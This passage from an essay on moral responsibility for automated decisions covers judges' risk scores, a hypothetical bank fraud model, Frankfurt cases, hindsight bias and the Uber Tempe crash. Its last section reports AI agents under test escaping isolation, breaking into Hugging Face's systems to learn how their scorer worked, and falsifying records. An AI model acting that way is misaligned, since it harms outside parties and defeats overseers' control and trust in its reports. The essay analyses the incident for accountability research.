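An earlier analysis of preliminary data from the same trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), also found little overall effect on the judge's decisions. But it found suggestive evidence that the scores made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men whom the tool rated as risky. A small average effect can therefore hide larger effects on particular people, so it doesn't show whether the judge decided any one person's case.

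These results may not carry over to sentencing. A bail decision depends largely on what the person will do next, which is what the tool predicts. A sentence also has to reflect what the offender deserves, so a sentencing judge has more grounds for setting a prediction aside.

### Automation bias and the wish for cover

Automation bias is the tendency to give an automated system's output too much weight. For example, a person might accept a wrong recommendation they would have caught on their own, or miss a problem because the system raised no alarm. The Dane County figures show that agreement with a system does not by itself establish automation bias.

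Fabrizio Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters assess 44 job applications for mathematical ability. According to Ethan Mollick's account, quoted in *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024), recruiters with high-quality AI advice grew careless and made worse decisions than those with poorer advice or none. If that is right, people may check a system less as it improves, and so be least prepared for the errors that remain. Buijsman used a similar finding to argue against the view that reliability is enough.

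Judges may also follow a recommendation to protect themselves from blame, whether or not they trust it. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared bail cases in Kentucky in which judges did and did not receive algorithmic recommendations. In marginal cases, recommendations of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent. Her results fit the idea that a recommendation shields judges from blame if a release turns out badly. Judges in Virginia told Stevenson and Doleac the same thing. Courts there used a separate score for sex offenders that could only lengthen the recommended sentence, yet after its introduction people convicted of rape received shorter sentences on average. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that a low score gave judges political cover for leniency they already favoured.

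A judge who uses a risk score as cover knows what she is doing and could do otherwise, so she meets both conditions for responsibility, however much the score softens public criticism. A judge who trusts the score too much could also do otherwise, but she doesn't notice when she has reason to. She may still be to blame if she could have noticed with reasonable care.

Risk scores seem to have had limited effects in courts so far. Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviews the research and concludes that they have had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions, though he also finds large gaps in what is known about how judges respond to them. Pruss (2023), in *Ghosting the Machine*, interviewed judges and other court officials about one such tool and describes judges' resistance to it.

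### Would an explanation help her to say no?

An explanation could help a judge spot a mistaken score, or it could make a mistaken score more persuasive. To find out which, an experimenter would have to give people some wrong advice, with and without explanations, and count how often they reject it. The overall accuracy of their decisions would not show which effect the explanations had.

Suppose a system gives correct yes-or-no advice in 80 cases out of 100. Without explanations, people accept 60 of the 80 correct recommendations and reject 10 of the 20 wrong ones, so they decide 70 cases correctly. Explanations make all the advice more convincing, and people now accept 72 of the correct recommendations but reject only four of the wrong ones. They decide 76 cases correctly but catch fewer than half as many errors. A hospital or a court might accept that trade-off. But the argument that explanations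 make Herbert responsible depends on his recognising bad advice, which people do less often with these explanations.

The Virginia and Dane County studies can't answer the question, since neither varied whether the judge received an explanation. But unlike COMPAS, the tools in both studies were ones a judge could understand. A Virginia judge who read the worksheets could see how the points added up, and so that a 20-year-old scored badly largely because of his age. Herbert needed the same kind of information about April's postcode. It may have encouraged judges to depart from young defendants' scores, but judges could see that a defendant was 20 without the worksheets, and they were lenient to the young before the scores existed. Because the worksheets only ranked defendants against one another, a judge could see why someone had scored high but not how likely a person with that score was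 to reoffend.

### What real control requires

This evidence gives defenders of advisory systems considerable support. Virginia's judges rejected more than half of the recommendations for diversion, and their departures partly followed a recognisable principle about youth. Dane County's judge went against about a quarter of the recommendations he or she saw, and probably did better than the formula would have done alone. Judges who behave like this are making decisions, and it would be odd to excuse them because a score was in the file.

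This reply seems right about judges in general, but the rate of departures is an imperfect guide to control. Control depends on whether a judge would notice a good reason to depart from a recommendation and could then act on it. A judge who overruled a third of recommendations by rolling a die would have very little control, despite departing often. Another might agree with a hundred recommendations in a row because all of them were sound, and still have been ready to reject an unsound one. Wisconsin's Department of Corrections expects its staff to disagree with scores in about 10 per cent of cases. That is a reasonable forecast, but staff who treated it as a quota would be disagreeing to meet a number rather than because they had good reason to.

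This kind of control requires both time to examine the case and relevant information, including some idea of what the recommendation is based on. Loomis's judge could reach his own view because he had plenty of evidence about Loomis, though he had almost none about COMPAS. If the score had been his only evidence, his power to reject it would have given him little control.

A judge also needs the authority to depart from the recommendation without facing unreasonable consequences. Virginia's judges formally had this authority, but a judge who disliked the sentence in a plea agreement could only reject the whole agreement and pass the case to a colleague. From 2009, legislators deciding whether to reappoint a judge also formally considered how closely the judge had followed the guidelines. Such pressures don't necessarily remove control, since people are often responsible for choices that have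 bad consequences for them, but they can make a legal power to depart harder to use than it looks.

Finally, the judge needs an alternative to jail. Stevenson and Doleac cite research suggesting that Virginia's judges diverted low-risk defendants more often where the county offered an alternative such as mental health treatment. Without a treatment programme, a judge may agree that a defendant should not be in jail but have no good way to keep him out.

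Each of these comes in degrees, so the difference between advisory and no-intervention systems is also a matter of degree. Imai (2025), one of the researchers on the Dane County trial, suggested in a talk that people may keep humans in charge of such decisions because they want to hold someone, rather than something, accountable. Putting a person at the end of the process achieves this only to the extent that she can affect the result. The analyst with two seconds per case nominally froze the account, but the customer has a stronger complaint against whoever designed her job that way.

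## Can a later explanation make someone blameworthy for a decision no one could stop?

In version B of the bank's case, nobody has even the hurried analyst's two seconds. The model freezes the account, the customer goes home without her medicine, and the letter explaining the freeze comes the next day. A fairly simple argument suggests that by then it is too late for the letter to make anyone blameworthy for what happened:

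1. Whether a person is blameworthy for a harm, and how much, depends only on what she did and on the control and knowledge she had up to the time of the harm.
2. Two histories can be identical up to that time, even if someone produces an explanation afterwards in one of them and nobody does in the other.
3. The person is therefore equally blameworthy for the harm in both histories.
4. If the explanation made her blameworthy, she would be blameworthy in the history with the explanation and not in the history without it.
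5. So the explanation does not make her blameworthy for the harm.

Suppose the bank keeps its records of each freeze on a single server. In one case, the server works and the customer gets her letter. In the other, a pipe bursts above the server the next morning, and nobody ever learns why the model froze her account. Blame might seem to fall on the night supervisor, who was on duty but could neither see nor stop individual freezes, or on the manager, who had cancelled the tests on pharmacy payments. If the supervisor is innocent when the pipe bursts, she is also innocent when the letter arrives, because she did and knew the same things that night in both cases. The manager may well be blameworthy, but if she is, she is blameworthy whether or not the records survive.

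The letter does affect whether the customer can reasonably accuse the manager, but only because it gives her evidence.

The argument covers only explanations that arrive too late for anyone to use them to prevent the harm, because the histories it compares have to match in every respect before the harm. A bank that owns a tool for explaining its model differs from a bank that doesn't, because its managers could have tried the tool on test payments before launch. The manager might then be more blameworthy, since she could have known more. An explanation can also arrive after the model's decision but before the harm. If it reached the supervisor at half past ten, while the pharmacy was still open, and the bank could lift a freeze within minutes, she could be blameworthy for leaving the freeze in place.

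The argument's first premise is also stronger than it needs to be. Adams (2014), in *No Fault Responsibility for Outcomes*, defends responsibility for bad outcomes even when the responsible person was not at fault. Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, traces responsibility for these harms to the people who delegated the task to the system, even if nobody had control or knowledge just before the harm. Both would reject the premise as it stands. But people delegate a task, or contribute to an outcome, before the harm is complete, so the two histories still match. The argument needs only the claim that nothing after the harm makes a person blameworthy for it, and anyone who thinks the letter can do so must deny that claim.

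### Responsibility without alternatives

*Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (Frankfurt, 1969) argues against the principle that someone is morally responsible for doing something only if she could have avoided doing it. Many people would be relying on this principle if they said that nobody at the bank is to blame simply because nobody could have stopped the freeze.

In Frankfurt's example, Black wants Jones to perform a certain action and can tell what Jones is about to decide. If Jones were about to decide against it, Black would make him do it by a threat, a potion or direct interference with his brain. But Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, and Black never has to act. Jones had no alternative, yet it would be odd to excuse him, because Black's plan had no influence on what he did. Frankfurt proposes a narrower principle, that a person is not responsible for an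 action if he did it only because he could not have done otherwise.

Frankfurt's reasoning does apply to some people who work with automated systems. Suppose the analyst in version A judges the payment suspicious and freezes the account. Unknown to her, the bank has installed a program that would have frozen the account if she had not. She could not have kept the account open, but she froze it on her own judgment, so the program does not excuse her. The same is true of a manager who approves the launch of version B when the chief executive would have overruled her refusal.

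Unlike Jones, who decided to do something and did it, the night supervisor made no decision that led to the freeze. Fischer (1997), in *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions*, distinguishes guidance control from regulative control. A driver has guidance control of her car when she steers it to the right, and regulative control when she could also steer it elsewhere. If a steering fault would have sent the car to the right whatever she did, but she steers it right herself, she has only guidance control. Fischer thinks guidance control is enough for responsibility. The supervisor has neither kind of control over the freeze, so Frankfurt's argument neither supports nor undermines holding her responsible.

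She might still be responsible for failing to prevent the harm. In "Sharks", a case Fischer developed with Ravizza, John sees a child struggling in the sea. He believes he could easily save the child, but he can't be bothered, and the child drowns. Unknown to him, sharks would have eaten him before he reached the child. Fischer holds that John is responsible for not trying to save the child, but not for failing to save the child.

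Suppose the supervisor now has a screen that shows each freeze, with a button marked "release". She sees the pharmacy payment and believes the button would let it through, but she goes back to her crossword instead of pressing it. In fact, the button only sends a request to colleagues who start work at nine. Like John, she is responsible for not trying, but not for the customer's night without medicine, because pressing the button would not have prevented it.

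Fischer's account of omissions has two conditions. The person's failure to act must come from a process of her own that can respond to reasons, so that she would at least sometimes act differently if she had good reason to. The outcome must also depend on what she does. John meets the first condition but not the second. In Frankfurt's variant, there are no sharks, but John would have felt an irresistible desire to do something else if he had started to think about rescuing the child. Frankfurt and Fischer both hold him responsible for not saving the child in that version, since he never had the desire and the child would have lived if he had swum out.

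Being unable to prevent the harm doesn't necessarily make the supervisor less blameworthy. Fischer (1986), in *Responsibility and Failure*, imagines a man who sees a mugging and decides not to call the police, unaware that someone has cut his phone line. He is responsible for not trying to call, whereas a man with a working phone would be responsible for not calling. Fischer thinks the two are equally blameworthy. By that reasoning, the customer could resent the supervisor as much as if the button had worked, though for not trying to stop the decision rather than for not stopping it. An engineer's later report that the button was useless would correct the accusation against the supervisor, but the accusation would have been just as mistaken without the report.

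It matters here that the supervisor thinks the button works. If she knows it does nothing, she can hardly be blamed for not pressing it. Levy argues more generally in *Excusing responsibility for the inevitable* that someone who knows what would have ensured the outcome anyway might have an excuse, even if she acts freely.

Excusing John may be inconsistent with holding Jones responsible. Swenson (2016), in *The Frankfurt Cases and Responsibility for Omissions*, gradually changes John's case. He first puts the sharks in a pen and adds an onlooker who would release them if John jumped in. He then removes the sharks, and the onlooker would instead give John an irresistible urge to stay on the beach if John seriously considered a rescue. In the last case, John saves the child, and the onlooker would have given him an irresistible urge to do so if he had seriously considered refraining. This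 case has the same structure as Jones's. Swenson sees no principled point in the series at which John becomes responsible, so if we excuse him in the first case, it seems we should give him no credit in the last. Cova (2017) rejects this argument and notes that most people hold agents like Jones responsible.

Neither outcome of this dispute would show that the letter makes the supervisor blameworthy. If Swenson is right, she has an excuse. If we instead hold John responsible for not saving the child, even though the sharks would have stopped him, then perhaps she is responsible for the customer's night without medicine. But she would be responsible because she ignored her screen, which she also did in the history with the burst pipe. Frankfurt's argument is an objection to the claim that no one can be responsible for what no one could stop, so a person can accept it and still accept every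 step of the two-histories argument.

### Moral luck

Kneer and Skoczeń (2023), in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, describe two drivers, Frank and Su, both alert and within the speed limit. A child jumps in front of Frank's car and dies, while Su gets to work without incident. If Frank is more to blame than Su, then blame depends partly on luck in how things turn out, which philosophers call resultant moral luck. If events after a driver's last choice can add to her blame, it might seem arbitrary to deny that a still later explanation could do the same.

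But Frank's morning and Su's differ in outcome, because a child dies in only one of them, whereas the bank's two histories contain the same harm. Someone who believes in moral luck has to accept that the outcome matters as well as conduct, control and knowledge, but she can still say that nothing after the harm does.

The explanation might change how much harm there is. Suppose the customer fears that thieves have her card details, and the letter reassures her, whereas after the burst pipe she worries for months. If blame grows with the total harm, the manager who cancelled the tests is less to blame in the history with the letter. This is a narrow exception to the claim that the manager is equally blameworthy in both histories, because a reassuring telephone call from a friend would have had the same effect, and neither the call nor the letter makes an innocent person blameworthy. An explanation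 could also do new harm, for instance if the customer's husband opened the letter and learned about medicine she had kept private. The question would then be whether the bank had been careless in sending it.

Many people don't accept that luck affects blame. Fischer imagines two equally drunk truck drivers who run a stop sign with equal recklessness, only one of whom hits a pedestrian. He thinks that only that driver is responsible for running someone over, but that the two are equally blameworthy. Most ordinary people seem to agree when they see both cases. In *No luck for moral luck*, Kneer and Machery (2019) found that the vast majority of participants who compared a lucky and an unlucky agent side by side judged them alike. When separate groups each saw only one agent, those who saw the unlucky one judged more harshly. Kneer and Machery traced the difference to how probable each group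 thought the bad outcome had been.

### How hindsight distorts judgments of foreseeability

Hindsight bias makes a bad outcome seem more predictable afterwards than it was beforehand. A later explanation makes the error look obvious, and people naturally blame others for missing something obvious. This could lead someone to think that the explanation had created blame.

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, asked participants whether a city should hire people to tend a bridge over the winter as a precaution against a flood that could damage someone's riverside property. Some considered the evidence at an imaginary hearing before anything had happened, and others considered parallel evidence at an imaginary trial after the flood. According to Temple Law School's *When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past* (2023), 24 per cent of those who judged in advance said the city should hire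 the bridge tenders, but 56.9 per cent of those who knew about the flood said it should have done so. The decision not to hire them, which most people would have made in advance, therefore looked negligent after the flood. The participants who knew about the flood also gave higher estimates of how likely it had been.

Kneer and Skoczeń studied how this happens in ten experiments with 2,043 participants. In one, a strawberry farmer houses her workers near a river that flooded two years earlier, and spends this year's flood protection money on their kitchens. Some participants read that a flood then killed three people, and others read that nothing happened. Those who read about the deaths thought she had less reason to expect a dry season, which made them more likely to say she should have been aware of the risk, and so to blame her. The deaths also affected their judgments about punishment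 more directly.

These participants learned about an outcome, not about how a model works, so we can't infer from the experiments how people react to post-hoc explanations. But an explanation could plausibly make the bias worse. Suppose the fraud model uses 200 facts about each payment. There are over 1.3 million ways to choose three of them, and the letter lists one set: the amount, the hour and the shop. Anyone who reads those three facts can think of a sick person buying medicine at night. The manager had no such list before launch. She might have thought of pharmacies anyway, and she had cancelled a test that concerned them. But a manager at another bank who had overlooked a more unusual combination could look just as careless afterwards.

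Kneer and Skoczeń found that it helped somewhat when participants estimated the risk before learning the outcome, or thought about how else things could have gone. It helped most when an expert stated how probable the harm had been beforehand. For the bank, the equivalent would be the error rates its managers had on file at launch. Someone judging the managers would do well to read those rates before the letter.

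We should still take some account of outcomes. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, treats the outcome of a decision as possible evidence of the decision's quality. Nobes and colleagues (2023) ask whether people who judge more harshly after a bad outcome are biased or are rationally updating their beliefs. Suppose developers test 10 of every 100 fraud models carelessly. Of those 10, eight wrongly freeze a pharmacy payment in their first month, as do 18 of the 90 tested with care. If all we know about a model is that it made this mistake, the chance that its developers were careless is 8 in 26, or about 31 per cent. That is roughly triple the original 10 per cent, but careful testing is still more likely. The freeze should change what we believe about the developers, but it doesn't change how carefully they tested the model.

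### Blaming people for the sake of the future

Some philosophers have reason to think that what happens after the harm can matter. *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI* (Gogoshin, 2024) surveys theories that justify holding people responsible by its effects. Schlick, Nowell-Smith and Smart emphasised that holding people responsible can regulate their behaviour. Dennett similarly argues that people who are at least roughly rational respond to the threat of punishment, so a society that holds them responsible gets more responsible behaviour. Vargas and McGeer describe a subtler effect than deterrence. They think that when others resent what we do, we learn to notice moral reasons we had missed and so become better moral agents.

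If these theorists are right about the purpose of blame, an explanation could matter a good deal. With the letter, the bank's directors can tell the manager which test she should have kept, and other managers will be more reluctant to cancel theirs. After the burst pipe, the directors could only blame people more or less at random, which would mainly teach staff to avoid working on fraud models. Blame does good in only one of the two histories, although they were identical until the harm was over.

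Whether this contradicts the two-histories argument depends on what the good effects are supposed to justify. They might justify the general practice of blaming people, including its rules about whom to blame. Those rules would presumably depend on whether a person had control and knowledge, because someone who had neither has little to learn from being blamed. A theorist who takes this view can accept the argument. The letter helps the directors apply the rules to the manager, but whether she met the conditions for blame was already settled.

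Alternatively, the effects might justify each act of blame separately. Then the letter could be part of what makes the manager blameworthy, but a theorist who says so must reject the first premise outright. This view seems to conflict strongly with ordinary judgment. If public anger at the night supervisor would persuade banks to install working release buttons, then on this view she would be blameworthy for a freeze she could neither see nor stop. The bank could also protect its manager by ensuring that nobody ever explained the decision. Most people would say that blaming the supervisor was useful and blaming the manager was not, but that this had no bearing on which of them deserved blame.

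A forward-looking theorist could reply that desert is the wrong thing to care about. Gogoshin contrasts forward-looking theories with what Pereboom calls basic desert, on which a person deserves blame just because she did something while understanding its moral status, and not because blaming her would have good results. Gogoshin assumes that AI does leave gaps in this kind of responsibility, but denies that the gaps are unique to AI or that they threaten what we ought to value. The two-histories argument has little force against someone who has given up on desert. It also can't settle whether a person may become responsible by *taking* responsibility afterwards, as Mason argues, though on her view people can do this only for their own actions, and an explanation alone would not be enough.

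### Hiding the explanation

Suppose the manager receives an internal report the next morning. It traces the freeze to the way the model treats late payments to pharmacies, which the cancelled tests would have revealed. She deletes the report and tells the customer there was a network fault. She could not have done this wrong if the pipe had burst, because there would have been no report to delete. Overall, she is more to blame in the history with the explanation.

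This doesn't conflict with the argument, which concerns blame for the freeze and the night without medicine. The manager is also to blame for the deception, but either kind of blame can exist without the other. If she had left the bank on the day of the freeze and her replacement had deleted the report the next morning, the replacement would be to blame for deceiving the customer but not for the freeze. If the manager had instead stayed and sent the customer the full report with an apology, she would have behaved well that morning, but she would still be to blame for the freeze because she had cancelled the tests.

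The two are easy to confuse because the same indifference to customers could be behind both. Her lie might be evidence that she knew about the risk all along, though people also lie about mistakes they made in good faith. If she leaves the model running unchanged after reading the report, she may be to blame if it freezes someone else's account the following night, because by then she knows what it does and can switch it off.

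## Can a later explanation show that someone was at fault earlier?

The bank's letter might help the customer find out who is to blame for the freeze, but it can't make anyone blameworthy, because it came afterward. To help, it has to connect the freeze to something a person did or failed to do beforehand. Investigators of automated harms often find such an act or omission quite easily, but it is harder for them to show that it was a fault.

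### Tracing a harm to an earlier choice

Fischer developed his account of guidance control with Mark Ravizza in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). As Kozlovski (2025) summarises it in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, a responsible person must be able to recognise and respond to the relevant reasons through a process of her own, not one produced by, for example, drugs or brainwashing. A drunk driver may fail this test when he crashes. He can still be responsible through tracing if, when he started drinking, he could respond to reasons and could reasonably have been expected to know where it might lead.

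Responsibility for the freeze can be traced to the bank's manager only if she had control and knowledge beforehand and something she did, such as cancelling the pharmacy tests, contributed to it.

The letter mainly helps to show contribution. Someone who reads that the freeze depended on the amount, the hour and the shop can infer that the cancelled tests would probably have exposed the problem. But the letter doesn't cover what the manager controlled or knew. An investigator would have to learn that from emails, minutes and test records, so an explanation of the model is usually only part of the case against anyone.

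### When ignorance is itself a fault

Suppose the manager ran the tests but never opened the report, so she didn't know that the model treated late pharmacy payments as suspicious. Zimmerman, in "Moral Responsibility and Ignorance" (1997), and Rosen, in "Culpability and Ignorance" (2003), argue that such people are harder to blame than they look. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Someone who does wrong out of ignorance is blameworthy for it only if she is blameworthy for her ignorance.
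2. She is blameworthy for her ignorance only if it resulted from an earlier act or omission for which she is blameworthy.
3. If she didn't know that the earlier act or omission was wrong, the same requirements apply to it.
4. So the search for blame can end only at something she knew was wrong when she did it.

The manager may have left the report unopened because she thought such reports never contained anything important. If so, we have to ask whether she was to blame for thinking that, and we may never reach a moment when she knowingly did wrong. Even if she had read the report, she might have blamelessly believed that it was acceptable to freeze some honest customers' accounts, and so still not have known she was doing wrong. Zimmerman concludes that people are blameworthy less often than we suppose. Rosen later argued that we can seldom be confident that anyone is blameworthy, because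 we can rarely tell whether someone acted against their own better judgment.

FitzPatrick replied in "Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance" (2008) that people can be to blame for ignorance they could reasonably have been expected to avoid, if it came from faults such as laziness or overconfidence. This seems right about the manager. Reading test reports was part of her job, and this one would have taken ten minutes. She could be at fault for ignoring it even if she never thought she was doing wrong.

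If Rosen is right, an account of how the model works will almost never establish blame, because it doesn't reveal whether the manager acted against her conscience. On FitzPatrick's view, it can help establish blame, since it may show that there was a problem to find and that a short check would have found it, although we would be judging her with hindsight.

### When the earlier choice gave no hint of the harm

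In "The Trouble with Tracing" (2005), Vargas objects that we often hold people responsible for results they could not have foreseen when they made their earlier choices. His example is Jeff, who as a teenager deliberately becomes a jerk because he thinks it will make him popular with girls. Many years later, this behaviour comes naturally to him, and as a manager he lays off employees in a thoughtless and hurtful way. Most of us would blame Jeff, but as a teenager he could hardly have foreseen the layoffs.

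Fischer and Tognazzini reply in "The Truth about Tracing" (2009) that he didn't need to foresee the layoffs in such detail. He could have known that if he became a jerk he would treat people badly, and the layoffs were an example of that.

The level of detail matters for machines too. In *The Start Button Problem*, Calderonio (2025) imagines a car factory that runs by itself without stopping once a person presses a button. In one run, the robots find that a part is missing and make a substitute out of other parts, so the finished car differs from the design. Calderonio thinks it may be too much to hold the person who pressed the button fully responsible, because she could neither foresee nor control the change. She couldn't have foreseen that particular substitute, but if she knew that the robots improvise when parts run out, she could have foreseen that a car might leave the factory with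 an untested part.

This reply can go too far, since anyone who builds anything can foresee that something will go wrong. It seems reasonable to ask whether the harm is described specifically enough that a person who foresaw it would have known what to do differently. The bank's manager learns nothing useful from "something will go wrong," but if she foresees that "some honest customers will lose access to their money at night, when nobody is there to restore it," she has a reason to staff a telephone line.

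### Three findings about one freeze

Even without the cancelled tests and the unopened report, an engineer who investigated the freeze after the customer complained might find mislabelled training data. The developer trained the model on past payments, each labelled as theft or honest. The data included 4,000 late payments to pharmacies, 600 of which the developer's staff had labelled as theft. In 450 of those cases, the customer had later confirmed making the payment, but nobody corrected the label. The true rate of theft was 150 in 4,000, or just under 4 per cent, but the model learned a rate of 15 per cent from the labels.

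This finding suggests that the developer was at fault, because its staff could have compared the labels with the confirmations. But if the bank supplied the labels and assured the developer that they were final, the bank may be at fault instead. And if the model keeps learning in use, the engineer may be unable to tell whether the pattern came from the labels. Porter and colleagues point out that design errors are hard to distinguish from errors a system has learned in operation.

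She might instead find that the bank had lowered a threshold despite its own test results. The model gives each payment a score out of 100 and freezes the account if the score is above the threshold. In the bank's tests, a threshold of 90 froze the accounts of 20 honest customers a night. Lowering it to 80 raised that number to 90 customers and stopped hardly any more theft. The manager chose 80 anyway. The customer's payment scored 84, so the account would not have been frozen at the higher threshold.

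This finding points to the deployer, because the manager controlled the threshold and had the figures, and the payment would have gone through at 90. But the finding doesn't prove by itself that she chose wrongly. Kozlovski argues that the reasons for and against the options sometimes don't show that one is best, and reasonable people might disagree about how many interrupted payments are worth one prevented theft. The engineer can report which threshold the manager chose and what followed, but someone still has to argue that 80 was indefensible. That argument is fairly easy here, because the manager froze 70 more honest customers' accounts a night for almost no benefit.

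Finally, the engineer might find that five facts coincided: the amount, the hour, the unfamiliar shop, an update to the customer's phone that afternoon, and a new card reader at the pharmacy. Any four would have left the score below the threshold. If the model uses 200 facts about each payment, there are more than 2.5 billion ways to choose five, so no developer could test them all. In this case, the labels were sound, the tests were thorough, and the bank used the recommended threshold.

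The discovery about the five facts does not show that anyone was at fault. The bank's managers may still be to blame for having nobody to answer the telephone at night, since they knew that the model made some mistakes, but the discovery does not strengthen that complaint.

The customer might receive the same letter in all three cases, because the amount, the hour and the shop contributed to the score each time. Even an accurate list of features doesn't show why the model gave them so much weight or why the bank froze accounts at that score. To find out whether anyone was at fault, she needs to know how people built the model and set it up, as well as what it did with her payment.

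### Why the search often fails

Baum and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that indirect responsibility will usually fill the gap that automated decisions leave. One is the problem of many hands. When many people contribute to a harm, it is difficult to assign responsibility to any of them. If a self-driving car kills a pedestrian, those responsible could include the company that built the car, the supplier of its laser sensors, the company that operated the car, and many individuals within each. The people responsible may be hard to identify, as they were after the Zeebrugge ferry disaster, and companies can exploit the confusion to avoid blame.

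Baum and colleagues allow that after-the-fact explanations may help determine what went wrong. Sharing responsibility doesn't necessarily reduce it. If the developer's staff left the labels uncorrected and the manager ignored a test that exposed the result, both could be fully to blame. The problem is more serious if fifty people each made a small and reasonable omission, because even a complete explanation would then show that nobody had done much wrong.

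Another reason is that people often can't foresee a system's harmful outputs. Even a thoroughly tested system may go wrong when features combine in an unusual way, as the five facts did. Fischer and Tognazzini's reply has some force here, because the bank could foresee wrongful freezes without foreseeing this one. The reply works less well in April's case. If the developers knew only that some bias could remain, they might, like Herbert with his general suspicion, be responsible for taking a risk with her application but not for the discrimination itself.

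The remaining reason applies even if everyone foresaw the errors. Suppose a hiring system is the least biased anyone could build, but still disadvantages Black queer women from poor backgrounds in rare cases. The people who built and used it seem to have done nothing wrong, so April cannot fittingly blame them. This reason is the hardest of the three to answer, because a full investigation would only confirm that they had acted well.

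Showing that it used the best available model is not enough to clear a company of fault. The relevant comparison is with other ways of making the decision, including slower ones that involve people. For example, a bank with the best fraud model could still hold suspicious payments for ten minutes while it telephoned the customer. An explanation can also undermine a claim that nothing better was available, for instance by showing that correcting 450 labels would have removed the error.

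### Meaningful human control

One response is to design systems so that somebody can bear responsibility if things go wrong. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed two conditions for this, adapted from Fischer and Ravizza, in their account of meaningful human control, a term from the debate over autonomous weapons. Kozlovski quotes their tracking condition, that "decision-making systems should track (relevant) human moral reasons". The system, which includes the machine and the people, rules and institutions around it, has to identify the reasons that matter in the situation, weigh them, and act accordingly.

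The tracing condition requires at least one person who understands what the system can do and appreciates her own moral responsibility for it. Naming someone does not satisfy the condition unless she has suitable training and the design makes it technically possible for her to act on her responsibility.

Version B fails the tracking condition if a customer's need for medicine makes no difference to what happens. The bank could improve this without changing the model, for example by letting small pharmacy payments through. Whether version B meets the tracing condition depends on how much understanding the condition requires, which Kozlovski says the framework deliberately leaves vague. A manager who has read the test results knows how the model typically behaves, but if she also has to know how it works inside, perhaps nobody at the bank meets the condition.

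This tracing condition is a standard for building and running a system, whereas tracing in Fischer and Ravizza's sense is a way to determine who is responsible for something that has already happened. Someone can still be to blame when a system fails the standard. For example, if an investigation finds that nobody at the bank understood the model, whoever decided to run it anyway may be to blame.

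### Explanations for designers and for users

*Explainable AI in the military domain* (Wood, 2024) argues that explainability is valuable mainly to the people who design weapon systems and those who investigate unexpected faults, and much less to the soldiers who deploy them. Many autonomous weapons, such as missiles that home in on radar signals, contain no AI. Soldiers need to predict when such a weapon will work and when it won't, and they can learn this in training without learning how the weapon was built. Wood extends the point to opaque AI by comparing it to animals in combat roles. A handler can work well with an animal whose behaviour she can predict but not fully explain.

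He favours close teams of people and machines over a general demand for explanations. He also warns that commanders might treat explainability as a formality and then take less care over how people and machines work together.

If Wood is right, a commander can meet the epistemic condition without an explanation. Suppose he knows that a weapon mistakes ambulances for army trucks in heavy rain, and he launches it in heavy rain. He is to blame whether or not he knows why it makes the mistake. Similarly, the bank's manager needed to know that the model froze late payments to pharmacies, but not which weights in the network caused it to do so.

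These predictions depend on experience, so they are least reliable for errors that nobody has seen before. Wood leaves those errors to troubleshooters, whose findings can also show whether the designers could have warned the commander. Explanations are therefore useful to people who suffered the harm, and to anyone investigating on their behalf, even if the soldier in the field has no use for them. Wood also assumes that armies and developers are acting in good faith, which an outside investigator can't assume.

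### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, a car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. The car was driving itself, but a safety driver sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary, so unlike in version B, a person could intervene. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents to establish their causes, not to assign blame, published its report in 2019.

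The Board found that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using its record of her earlier movements, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path.

Uber both developed and deployed the driving system, and several of its decisions contributed to this. Its engineers had not designed the software to expect pedestrians outside crosswalks. They had built in a one-second delay before emergency braking to avoid braking for false alarms. Uber had also disabled the manufacturer's emergency braking while the car drove itself, and had stopped putting a second employee in the car.

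The Board named the safety driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. She had been looking at her phone, and the Board thought she would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe if she had been watching the road. It said Uber had contributed by assessing risks inadequately, overseeing its drivers poorly, and failing to deal with their tendency to stop paying attention when the automation seemed to work.

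Explaining the software was useful here because its failures corresponded to choices that people had made. Nobody could have predicted the sequence in which it misclassified Herzberg, but any engineer knows that people cross roads where there is no crosswalk. This is good evidence of an earlier fault, although the Board did not call it that.

The crash also complicates one advantage Baum and colleagues see in keeping a person involved, that this person is easy to identify as a candidate for responsibility. The safety driver was easy to identify, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Prosecutors had decided in 2019 that there was no basis for charging Uber. The driver may well have deserved blame, but so may the people who gave her a monotonous job, removed her colleague and did little to check whether she was watching. Kozlovski uses the crash to argue that a company cannot satisfy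 the tracing condition by arbitrarily designating the safety driver as responsible.

### The Hugging Face investigations

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its AI agents, programs in which a model uses software tools to carry out tasks. It gave them security exercises and meant to isolate them from the internet and from one another. Between 11 and 13 July, some of the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is a separate investigation by researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks.

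METR studied about 1,300 transcripts containing the reasoning that the models wrote out as they worked, and looked closely at 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An analysis of those agents' transcripts found that 97 showed interest in the program that scored their answers, and 89 in solutions or other agents' attempts. METR concluded that the main motive for the attack seemed to be learning how the scorer worked. Many agents also wrote that Hugging Face was outside their task. One described the activity as malicious and took no part.

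The figures make these findings look more certain than they are. METR relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the transcripts and did not have time to check the classification of the 100 carefully. The model it used, GPT-5.6 Sol, had taken part in the attack and tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reviewing. Some agents had also falsified small parts of their records, apparently as experiments. Even a complete transcript does not show how accurately the written reasoning describes what caused the behaviour.

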